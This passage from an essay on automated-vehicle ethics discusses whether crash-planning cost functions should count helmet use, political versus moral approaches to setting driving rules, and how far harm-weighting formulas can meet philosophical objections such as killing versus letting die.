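Leben quotes an article by Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist who writes that he might stop wearing a helmet if it made him a target for automated vehicles. That would probably be unwise. Kirkpatrick cites an estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 percent. If a rider without a helmet has a 500 in a million chance of dying each year, wearing one lowers that risk by at least 110 in a million. Automated vehicles would have to add more than that to the risk of riders with helmets to make wearing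 one a bad choice, and dilemmas of this kind should be far rarer.

Penalising riders for wearing helmets would be unfair even if they all kept wearing them. A planner that considered helmet use in ordinary driving could also give helmeted riders slightly less room all the time, so the objection applies even if dilemmas are rare. Kauppinen's argument about responsibility does not justify hitting the rider without a helmet either, because riding without one does not create the danger of a collision.

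Leaving helmets out of the harm model, as the Munich group does, is a simple solution. Suppose a crash would seriously injure a rider with a helmet 40% of the time and a rider without one 60% of the time. A car that chose between them at random, instead of always hitting the rider with the helmet, would cause ten more serious injuries in every 100 such crashes. This increase seems acceptable in rare emergencies, especially if riders would otherwise lose part of the protection they paid for.

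### Political questions

Several writers think philosophers have been asking the wrong kind of question. Himmelreich argues that trolley cases are about what one person should do, but a society has to choose rules for people who disagree about morality. He therefore wants a compromise that the public can accept, and more attention to everyday situations such as approaching a crossing with a poor view.

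In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez distinguish moral questions, which a person asks about how to treat other people's interests, from political questions, which are about how a community can achieve its own ends. A driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question, but a legislator writing rules for software faces a political one, in emergencies as well as in everyday traffic. They argue that the legislator should therefore treat the public's moral beliefs as facts to take into account, not as the answer.

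Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think car buyers should not choose their own ethical settings. They want all the automated vehicles in a territory to follow shared rules, as a single fleet. They suggest that a community trying to save as many lives as possible might give pedestrians priority in most circumstances, because they are the weaker side. They argue that this would not favour one part of society, since anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next.

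That argument works for people who regularly walk and drive. Someone who cannot walk far and depends on a car would lose more from pedestrian priority than they gain. The rule may still be fair, but its defenders would have to explain why to that person, as Rawls and Scanlon require.

Keeling defends the role of moral arguments in politics. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral reasons, and the public accepts them. If a society voted for vehicles that followed an immoral principle, the principle's immorality would be a reason to reject the result. Keeling agrees that the rules for automated vehicles need broad public acceptance, but denies that adding up people's preferences is enough to find the right rules.

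Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also reject simply adding up preferences. They want legislators to serve the general ends of the community, such as safety and freedom, and leave empirical research to establish what those ends are and how people rank them. But a community could rank quick journeys far above the safety of cyclists. By this political standard, a law that served that ranking would be good politics, although people could still condemn it as immoral. Cyclists would need that moral criticism to challenge the law, so the political approach cannot replace moral argument.

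One objection concerns who should have the authority to decide how to weigh different harms. Even if a company's engineers chose excellent weights after reading the philosophy, pedestrians could still say that nobody had given the company the right to choose for them.

### What a cost function can include

A different formula would be enough to meet many of these objections. Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include whether the vehicle killed someone or let them die, so a planner could penalise killing and letting die differently. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that a combination of average risk, equality and maximin can meet all of Keeling's challenges to Leben if the weights are right.

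| Objection | Possible change | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small benefits outweigh a serious injury | Ignore minor losses, or limit each person's risk | Where to set the limit |
| One person bears most of the risk | Add a cost for inequality or for the worst harm | How much weight to give it |
| Killing is worse than letting die | Give killing a higher cost | Which deaths count as killings |
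| Some people created the danger | Discount their risk | Judging what they knew |
| Careful people become targets | Leave out protective equipment | More injuries in some crashes |

Kauppinen notes that a sophisticated form of consequentialism could accommodate everything in his argument, but this does not mean that the objections were mistaken. A planner that weights killing more heavily than letting die no longer simply minimises harm, because it applies Foot's distinction, a moral judgement that the planner's formula expresses but does not justify.

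Other objections cannot be met within the cost function for a single trajectory, because Hansson's condition and Frick's comparison depend on a person's prospects across all the traffic they encounter. When a car overtakes a cyclist, its planner has no data on whether she also rides in automated cars. Regulators could compare the prospects of passengers, cyclists and pedestrians for a whole fleet, and reject a policy that leaves one group worse off. The car could still use the cost function to select each path, but that function would no longer be the final test of whether the policy was fair.

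The most direct objection to minimising total harm is that nobody may trade one person's life for the lives of others, however many that would save. In German law, the principle of human dignity similarly bars the state from deliberately killing innocent people to save others. A planner can follow such a ban in an emergency by not steering towards a bystander. But all driving carries some small risk of killing someone, so even people who reject trading lives have to say which risks they will allow.
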